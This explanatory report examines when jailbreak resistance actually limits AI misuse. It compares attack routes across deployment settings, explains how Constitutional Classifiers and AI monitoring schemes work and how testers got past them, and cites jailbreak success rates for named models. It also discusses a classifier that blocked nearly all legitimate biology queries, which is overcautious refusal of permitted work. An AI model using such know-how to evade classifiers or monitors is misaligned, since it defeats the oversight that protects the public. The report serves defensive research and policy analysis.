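# When jailbreak resistance is what stops AI misuse, and when it makes no difference

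## How a model can be attacked in each kind of deployment

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. Some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm, such as breaking into computers or making a weapon. Developers therefore train models to refuse certain requests, and many also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block inputs or outputs they judge harmful. Users try to get round these safeguards, usually by rewording their requests, and developers spend heavily on preventing this.

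Input robustness is how well a system follows its rules when someone crafts inputs to make it break them. A developer can greatly improve it and still prevent no harm if attackers have an easier way to get what they want. Whether they do depends on how the developer deploys the model and what the attackers want.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and weight tampering

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the primary user of the system. The attacker controls only what they send to the model. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that in many cases it is unclear who the victim is. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get hacking advice has not yet hurt anybody, and any harm that follows falls on a person outside the conversation.

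A single harmful answer is rarely very useful to a serious attacker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), which presents the view of a UK AI Security Institute team that tests models by attacking them, concentrates on universal jailbreaks. These work across a whole class of harmful requests, so a user can keep using one throughout a project that takes many exchanges with the model.

In prompt injection, someone other than the agent's user hides instructions in content that the agent reads. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by opening web pages, reading email or running code. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists web pages, emails and documents as typical hiding places, and stolen data and unauthorized actions among the results. The user has done nothing wrong and, as NIST points out, is often the one harmed. According to Zhou,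 Luo and colleagues (2026) in *From Models to Services*, research on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, while research on prompt injection assumes a malicious third party and a benign user.

Injection is possible because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes. Zhou and colleagues find that nothing in current models enforces the boundaries between them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, ranks inputs by how much trust they deserve: full trust for the platform's own system prompt, high trust for the application developer's prompt, medium trust for the user's message, and none for web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and the outputs of most tools. An injection succeeds when the model treats text from one of these untrusted sources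 as if it had the authority of the system prompt.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In March 2024, the programmer Simon Willison complained that others kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). Usage still varies. NIST also recognizes *direct* prompt injection, in which users override the instructions that an application's developer wrote. *SoK* does too, because it defines injection by how the attack works and a jailbreak by its goal and target. These definitions are sensible for sorting techniques, but less useful for asking who can do what to whom, since they put hostile users and hostile strangers under one name. In this report, "prompt injection" without a qualifier therefore means the indirect kind, in which the attacker is a stranger rather than the user. The two kinds of attack can also overlap in practice. According to *From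 AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an injection that takes over an agent may then cause it to use its tools unsafely.

Weight tampering means changing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, so that its safeguards stop working. The attacker does this through further training or direct editing, not through the wording of inputs, and so must hold a copy of the weights or have permission to train them further. The eventual victim is again an outsider. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for this kind of attack, counts a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general abilities. But *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* points out that an attacker can use a model that is damaged in every other respect, as long as it still provides the harmful information.

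Tampering can also happen by accident, when a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its safeguards in the process. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes a closely related method, in which users alter the model's internal states while it runs and leave the weights unchanged. This also requires a copy of the weights.

### Four settings

**A closed model** is one that people can reach only through a service its developer runs. An attacker can only send queries, while the developer controls the classifiers and logs and can ban accounts or change or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

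An attacker stopped by one company's closed model may succeed by switching to another company's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), a test of leading models by the research organization FAR.AI, found that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same methods produced none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

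Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards than the public version has. An attacker who got through the vetting or took over a vetted account would have much less need for a jailbreak. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified organizations use several Claude models for defensive security work without the default restrictions on dual-use requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

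**A closed model that customers may fine-tune** gives the attacker more options. Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the customer chooses and uploads. The developer runs the training, and the customer then uses the altered model through the service. The customer never sees the weights but can change them, which is why NIST puts fine-tuning services in the same category of access as downloadable weights. Zhou and colleagues cite an early experiment that undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. That model is long out of date, and providers screen the training data that customers upload, but researchers later got harmful data past the screening.

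OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, while Google still offers it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access to it on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Google Cloud announced that fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on November 20, 2026.

**An open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A developer can publish classifiers alongside it, but users can leave them off. Casper and colleagues note that the developer also cannot check who its users are, watch for misuse or recall the model. They contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If gpt-oss-120b proved dangerous, OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working. An attacker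 may not need to do the tampering themselves, since thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable the safeguards.

Using a downloaded model still costs money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, argues that open weights replace a provider's fees with spending on computing power, engineering and checking the results. An open-weight model that is too weak for an attack can still make it easier to jailbreak a closed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, without the monitoring that closed providers apply.

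**An agent that reads untrusted content** may contain any of these models, but the attacker is now a stranger with no account, no copy of the weights and perhaps no contact with the model at all. The attacker has what NIST calls "resource control", the ability to alter something that the system will take in while it works. Because the agent acts with its user's permissions, the attacker can use the altered text to reach whatever the user has allowed the agent to access.

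| Setting | Attacker | Access | Alternative routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | A user of the service | Inputs to the model | A less guarded closed model; an open-weight model; a trusted-access account; tools and expertise that involve no AI |
| Closed model with fine-tuning | A customer of the service | Inputs, and the examples used in further training | A jailbreak of the unaltered model; every alternative open to a closed model's user |
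| Open-weight model | Anyone with a copy | Inputs, weights, internal states and any filter around the model | A version that someone else has already altered; a jailbreak; another model, open or closed |
| Agent reading untrusted content | A stranger who can write or alter what the agent reads | Web pages, emails, documents, tool outputs | Other attacks on the same victim, such as malware, a stolen password or a bribed insider |

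### The cheapest route

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a computer security paper, proposes comparing routes of attack by drawing a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. The cost of reaching the goal is that of the cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, or the sum of all the branches if the attacker must complete every one.

To apply this to AI, let k be the capability the attacker wants, R(k) the set of routes that reach it, and c(r) the total cost of route r, with all its steps added together. The attacker pays

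C(k) = min c(r), taken over all routes r in R(k).

The binding constraint is the obstacle that determines C(k), so strengthening it makes the attack harder. If J is the effort the jailbreak takes and A is the effort the easiest alternative takes, then C(k) = min(J, A). Input robustness raises J. While J is less than A, input robustness is the binding constraint, and each hour it adds to the jailbreak adds an hour to the attack, until J equals A. When J is greater than A, the attacker uses the alternative, and more input robustness doesn't change C(k).

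Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that a jailbreak takes 10 hours of work and the attacker's next quickest route takes 60. If the developer strengthens its safeguards until the jailbreak takes 60 hours, the attack requires six times as much work. Raising the jailbreak to 400 hours adds no further protection, because the attacker can still use the 60-hour route. To get further, the developer would have to make that route harder too, which it may not be able to do. Now suppose someone releases a downloadable model of equal ability that takes 4 hours to set up and strip of its safeguards. The attacker then needs only 4 hours whether the jailbreak takes 10, 60 or 400, so neither of the developer's improvements has any effect.

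Schneier describes a real case of the same error. Users of the email encryption program PGP worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, although breaking the key was never the easiest way to read their mail. He compares choosing the longer key to driving an enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

The formula counts only routes that reach k, so a jailbreak counts only if it leaves the model capable enough. Earlier evidence suggested that elaborate jailbreaks distract a model enough to make it markedly less capable, a loss called the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five models and five benchmarks, and found that it shrinks as models improve. For the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, the loss was negligible on four of the five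 benchmarks. For strong models, R(k) should therefore include the jailbreak at close to full value.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker. Schneier insists that an attack tree means little without knowledge of the attackers' skill, money, access and willingness to take risks. A criminal group with an engineer may find the downloadable model easiest to use, while a chatbot may be the only practical option for a lone novice who has never run such a model. Attacks also get easier as knowledge of them spreads. Davies describes testers who broke one model in about ten minutes because they already knew of a public attack that worked, which presumably took longer to devise.

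### What the attacker wants

J and A both depend on the capability in question. J varies within a single model because developers concentrate their defenses on a few dangers. Davies reports a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A varies too. Almost anyone can write a passable scam email without AI, so A is close to zero there whatever the developer does. When only the newest closed models have a capability, R(k) contains no downloadable model until open-weight models catch up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) puts this delay, the capability lag, at four to seven months in recent cybersecurity evaluations. The same safeguard on the same model can therefore bind for one capability and be irrelevant for another, and it can stop binding as soon as another company releases the weights of a model with that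 capability.

Prompt injection fits the formula too, but with a different k. The attacker usually wants something that belongs to a particular victim, such as the contents of an inbox or the authority to make a payment, and a downloaded model with no safeguards has neither. The attacker also cannot switch to a weaker model, because the victim chose the model that reads their mail. So although open-weight models can cut A to almost nothing for someone who wants hacking advice, their spread does not by itself give attackers access to anyone's inbox.

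An attacker who wants to inject instructions into a particular person's agent has other options, but they all target the same person. For reading one person's encrypted messages, Schneier lists keystroke-recording software, a hidden camera pointed at the screen and guessing the passphrase, among others. The difficulty of an injection should be compared with the difficulty of these methods. An attacker who will accept any victim can leave instructions on public web pages and wait for a poorly defended agent to read them. A robust agent still protects its own user from that attacker, but some of the harm will shift to people whose agents are weaker.

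## The case that resisting jailbreaks decides the misuse of closed models

The argument that jailbreak resistance is central to preventing misuse dates from 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the strongest models. It assumes that dangerous abilities appear in closed models well before anyone can download a model that has them, and that people who want to misuse those abilities can open an ordinary account. Such a person can only use prompts, so what limits misuse is how well the model resists jailbreaks.

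The developer could also monitor users and ban those who seem dangerous, but monitoring has a similar weakness. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages. If a person needs 15 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 75 minutes, which at $10 an hour would cost $12.50 of the $20. Developers therefore leave most of the checking to other AI systems. These read the same text as the model they guard, and an attacker who can fool the model may learn to fool them too.

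The argument doesn't require a perfect defense, because few people can devise a new jailbreak and a safeguard that only experts can beat still keeps out most would-be attackers. In 2023, even that level of protection was largely a hope. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier, and Anthropic still knew of no fully robust model in commercial use.

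Developers have since come to rely heavily on such safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the one for general use, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A member of the public who could reliably get past those safeguards would have much of what Anthropic withholds. In its strongest form, the view is that publicly releasing a model like Fable 5.1 is defensible only if the model resists jailbreaks.

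### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented safeguard of this kind. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wanted to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They had in mind a non-expert attacker who needs detailed, correct answers at many stages of a project and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so they concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

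They begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. The rules might allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but block one for mustard gas. The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry will tend to block chemistry homework too.

A language model trained without refusals then writes requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. Software translates and rewords these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers also learn to recognize ordinary use. The result is a very large set of labeled examples. If a new danger emerges, the developer can amend the rules and generate a new set.

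With these examples the researchers train two classifiers, which are themselves language models. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it, because users expect to see words appear at once and the developer can't take back what they have already read. After each token it estimates

p(the complete answer is harmful | the tokens so far),

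and if the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. During training, the researchers compare the estimate at every point with the label of the whole answer, which teaches the classifier to recognize a harmful answer from its opening.

An attacker's prompt must therefore get past the input classifier, overcome the model's training to refuse, and produce an answer that the output classifier lets through. The classifiers' thresholds also determine how much harmless traffic the system blocks. A developer can make almost any classifier look robust by setting its threshold low enough, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate.

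### The private and public tests of 2025

Anthropic tested the method against human attackers twice, under different conditions. In the private test, run through the security company HackerOne, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that could get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they report "over 3,000 hours".

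None of the 113 reports that participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, where success meant giving at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When the researchers required the full detail, even the most successful participant managed only six questions across all their reports combined. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it depended on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

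Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a chain of steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets only partial information. If every step needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so a safeguard that often fails can still prevent most of the harm. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and an attacker who can fill the gaps from a textbook or another model would do much better.

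The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which was too much for practical use. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, this time for chemical weapons only, and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

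The public challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, and anyone could enter. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. Then four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

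Participants had two advantages that a criminal would lack. They got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. But real attackers have more than a week.

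These totals overstate the effort a jailbreak takes, because the 3,700 hours were spread across 339 people, nearly all of whom failed. The winners can have spent only a small part of that time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of J from later tests of a system of the original design. Testers found four universal jailbreaks and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. For a skilled person, then, J was closer to a week's work than to the two years that 3,700 hours would take.

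### What later versions changed

The original design used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and attackers had learned to make both the request and the answer look harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

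The researchers then reduced the compute needed in two steps. They first put a small classifier in front of a better one. The small classifier screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10%. It doesn't refuse anything itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. They later replaced it with a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

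Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard, relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
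| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of running its model.

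The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure in that column is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about four in that many attempts. Some of the difference could be luck, and the testers did not face the same questions and rewards throughout.

The improvement in false positives also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, where the researchers rebuilt the old design and measured it alongside the new ones, the drop is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

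Testers in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They had found none for the third design either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward program therefore gives a fair idea of how a system stands up to skilled freelancers, but is a poor guide to how it would fare against a well-equipped team.

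### Forty times the effort, and still a way in

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the best-known measurement of jailbreak resistance from outside the AI companies. It compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

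The ten-minute attack was already public, but the experts had to develop the seven-hour one themselves. This shows that the later system withstood the attacks anyone could have copied, which may be the more important change for a novice. It doesn't show that inventing a jailbreak became 40 times harder, because only the seven-hour figure includes the work of developing an attack. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its own experts. It also cautions that the test measured whether a model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

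The same institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. A state weapons program can easily spare an expert for a day, but seven hours of expert work is a barrier to people who lack the skill and have no one to supply it. The case for closed-model safeguards is strongest when such people are the threat.

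More capable models have not been more robust by default. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A stronger model can be easier to attack if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Davies attributes the improvements in robustness to engineering investment. This means that spending on safeguards has an effect, but a company will not get robust safeguards merely by training a better model.

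### Tests of the 2026 models

Results from 2026 look contradictory because some attacks were fixed in advance and others adapted to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, made up of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. No combination was universal against Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or their successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

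Testers who were free to adapt their attacks nevertheless jailbroke GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK testers found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic sessions. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but Timm and colleagues do not claim that a model that passes their test is secure. They regard the test as a minimum, which a developer can meet by adopting defenses that its competitors already use and have publicly described.

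*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on the two models, using 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three AI models checked each apparent success by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves after each failure.

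Other measurements suggest steady improvement, though each has a limitation. The bug-bounty company 0DIN tests new models against a catalog of known attacks. Its *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 130 attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model in June 2026, before 0DIN had finished testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

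The 59% figure is for a model in which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI attributes the figure to changes in the model's training, but it also runs classifiers on top of the model, so the two tests may well have measured different layers of the defense. They also used different attacks. A model is robust only relative to a particular set of attacks and safeguards, so percentages from different tests aren't comparable.

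### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answers

Until recently, defenders could also hope that the jailbreak tax would leave an attacker who got past a good safeguard with a much weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of capability on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but under two jailbreaks it got 32.3% and 49%. Even then, the gap between the two jailbreaks concerned the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find ones that weakened the model less.

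*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 paper from Anthropic, tested jailbreaks that came mostly from experienced testers attacking real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The most effective attack lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on the three models that Anthropic protects with them. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did not make the answers any worse. So, at least for this attack, a stronger classifier can't be counted on to force attackers to accept worse answers.

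Jailbreaks may still make models worse at harder work. Across all the models, they reduced scores by 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and by 12.0% on one that mainly tested recall of biological facts. In a preliminary experiment, they reduced performance by an average of 40% when a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training acted as an agent on a longer task. The main results come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from months of laboratory work or an intrusion into a company's network. An attacker can expect to get nearly all the facts a jailbroken model knows, but may still find it noticeably worse at carrying out a long project.

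The researchers advise developers not to count on any such loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. If that is right, the only protection is the difficulty of finding a jailbreak and continuing to use it. This supports the view that input robustness matters for closed models. It also means that little else prevents misuse when a strong model's safeguards fail.

### Whether attack or defense scales better

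An attacker pays for a universal jailbreak once and can then use it many times. Let F be the hours needed to find it, u the hours needed for each project that uses it, and n the number of projects that use it before the developer stops it from working. The effort per project is

J = F/n + u.

If finding a jailbreak takes 100 hours (F) and using it takes 1 hour per project (u), a single project needs 101 hours. If a hundred projects share the jailbreak, each needs 2. A developer can therefore protect its model by raising F with better classifiers, or by limiting the number of projects that share a jailbreak (n) by noticing and closing jailbreaks quickly. Only the provider of a closed model can do the second. The public challenge of 2025 disabled this second defence, and the hours that researchers report from other tests are mostly estimates of F alone. These figures probably understate the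 time a criminal would need on a live service where the provider responds quickly, and overstate it where jailbreaks circulate for weeks.

Automation is lowering F. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attacks that most often succeeded against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also automated. Automated searches for jailbreaks rely more on computing power and queries, which get cheaper over time, than on rare experts.

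Defenders can automate too. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers generally became more robust with a larger model, more training data and more varied changes to the training examples. A developer can pay for all three. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and attacks it with its own automated systems. When a defender finds an attack first, it becomes training data for the next version.

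So far, defenses have done well against attacks that many people reuse. Systems that a copied prompt could once break in ten minutes now withstand hundreds of combinations of known techniques, and in the best case the defense adds only about 1% more computing. Defenses have done much worse against patient attackers who can adapt, and testers allowed to adapt have kept finding ways in. To stop such attackers, a developer has to catch them while they are still searching for a jailbreak, when they are sending many suspicious queries from accounts the developer controls.

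### What false positives cost users

As these safeguards come to need less computing power, their main drawback is that they refuse honest users. An average refusal rate hides most of this problem. If one query in a thousand comes from a working virologist and the classifier blocks all of them, the average rate is only 0.1%, but the model is useless for virology. Sharma and colleagues saw a mild form of this in 2025, when their improved classifiers raised refusals more on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

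*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, a classifier blocked almost all biology queries. The system passed blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so users still got an answer, though a weaker one. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork benefited most.

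Professional biologists benefited least. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company defended the broad block by saying that, by its own assessment, the model could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. This defense depends mostly on the first claim, because if a comparable model were available without the block, the block would hinder virologists without making anyone safer.

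Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error at once, and the August revision suggests that much of the original block was unnecessary caution. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the cybersecurity classifier Anthropic introduced when it restored access to the model flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

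Some false positives will remain however good the classifiers become. A scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against, and may ask exactly the same questions as someone planning to release that pathogen. In that case, a classifier given only the conversation can't tell them apart. To help the scientist without helping the attacker, the AI developer has to know who is asking, and Anthropic now offers verified life scientists versions of its models with looser biology safeguards.

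## The case that misuse can be managed without robust models

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that a company that knows who is using its model could prevent catastrophic misuse even if people could jailbreak the model. He assumed models no more robust than Claude 2 and GPT-4. He agreed that better robustness would make the job easier, but researchers had made only slow progress on it in ten years, and he thought identity checks, monitoring and bans could provide most of the protection.

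### Biology: a few attackers with many questions

Greenblatt pictures a small team of people who want to build a biological weapon but aren't top experts. Without AI they would get stuck, as he suggests may have happened to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. A model could give them many hours of the advice that human experts would refuse to give. He therefore assumes that an attack takes hundreds or possibly thousands of queries, and each one is a chance for the AI company to notice.

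The company first removes biology data, especially on virology and synthetic biology, from its training text, and checks that the model knows little about the subject. A would-be bioterrorist who jailbreaks this model gains very little. Scientists who need the missing knowledge use a separate service, or "endpoint", which runs a version of the model trained further on the biology data.

Customers must verify their identity to use the endpoint, for example with a passport. This makes it hard to open a second account and helps the police identify the customer. The endpoint also costs more, perhaps five times the normal price, to discourage unnecessary use and pay for the supervision. The company trains the model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt doesn't consider this very important to the plan.

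His proposal relies more on a varied group of AI monitors. One might be as capable as the model it watches and another weaker. Some might read only the question or only the answer, and others a paraphrase. A prompt that fools one monitor is then less likely to fool them all, although a monitor that sees less is also worse at its ordinary job. Biologists read the exchanges that the monitors rank as most suspicious, and perhaps a random sample of the rest. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user and reports them to the FBI. The company also bans users who attempt a jailbreak.

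Users don't learn that a monitor has flagged them until they are banned, so attackers can't use flags to work out how to reword a request, as they can with refusals. Greenblatt also considered sending moderately suspicious queries to a weaker model, but warned that this would let attackers experiment. Anthropic later adopted this measure for biology requests to Claude Fable 5, and users can see when a request is rerouted.

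To test the plan, the company would ask several teams of biologists and language-model specialists to get about 50 varied bioterrorism queries past the monitors. The teams would know the general design and could practice on a copy built from open-weight models. The plan would pass if the company almost always caught the teams.

### Cybercrime: many attackers and a budget for harm

Thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, already hack for pay. Unless a model is far better than they are, it does harm mainly by making their work cheaper, so the damage grows with the amount of use. Greenblatt suggests that a company could keep the damage below $100 million by limiting criminal queries to 100,000, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. The company can therefore tolerate many more missed queries in cybercrime than in biology, where a few hundred could contribute to a catastrophe.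 On this estimate, a few hundred missed queries in cybercrime would do a few hundred thousand dollars of damage.

A company has fewer tools against hacking than against the misuse of virology. It can't remove hacking from a model's training as easily, because customers want the main model to be good at programming. The monitoring must therefore cover the main service and be cheap. Weak monitors would check every query, stronger ones would check a random sample plus whatever looked suspicious, and people would read perhaps 0.01% of queries. Greenblatt doubted that a company could require every customer to prove their identity. Without identity checks, a banned user can return under another name, so he proposed estimating the total damage and introducing the checks if it passed a set limit.

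Fine-tuning complicates both plans, since a customer could give the model knowledge that the monitors lack. Greenblatt suggested offering fine-tuning only under large corporate contracts.

His assumption that AI mostly makes hackers cheaper may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to a group of organizations that secure the most critical software. It would have little reason to be so strict if it expected each criminal query to do only $1,000 of damage.

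### The monitoring calculation

Greenblatt gives an example for biology. Suppose that reviewers can read 0.1% of all queries, that an attack needs n harmful queries, and that the monitors flag each of these for review with probability p. If the misses are independent, the chance that reviewers see at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If monitors have a p = 5% chance of catching each harmful query and an attacker sends n = 100, the chance that all 100 get past is only 0.6%. The chance of catching the attacker at least once, P, is therefore 99.4%, and reviewers would see a query from half of all attackers by the fourteenth attempt. A filter that missed 19 of every 20 harmful queries would be useless, but a monitor with the same miss rate can still work because it has to catch the attacker only once.

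| Harmful queries needed | Chance of a catch, p = 1% | Chance of a catch, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |

The plan is much weaker if a few answers are enough to be dangerous. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model might help through occasional, very good answers, in which case 1 to 30 queries would be dangerous. He doubts that this would help bioterrorists much, but says the disagreement could depend on this. One reader replied that a few answers are more likely to be enough as models overtake human experts. States that can already hire ordinary experts would then also have a reason to attack the model. Anthropic now reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

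A large number of attackers is another problem. If 200 teams tried, each with a 0.6% chance of finishing unnoticed, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Greenblatt would therefore require the company to close the endpoint or pay for much stricter review once more than three FBI investigations were open. If the teams tried one at a time, the chance that one succeeded before the fourth investigation would be about 2%.

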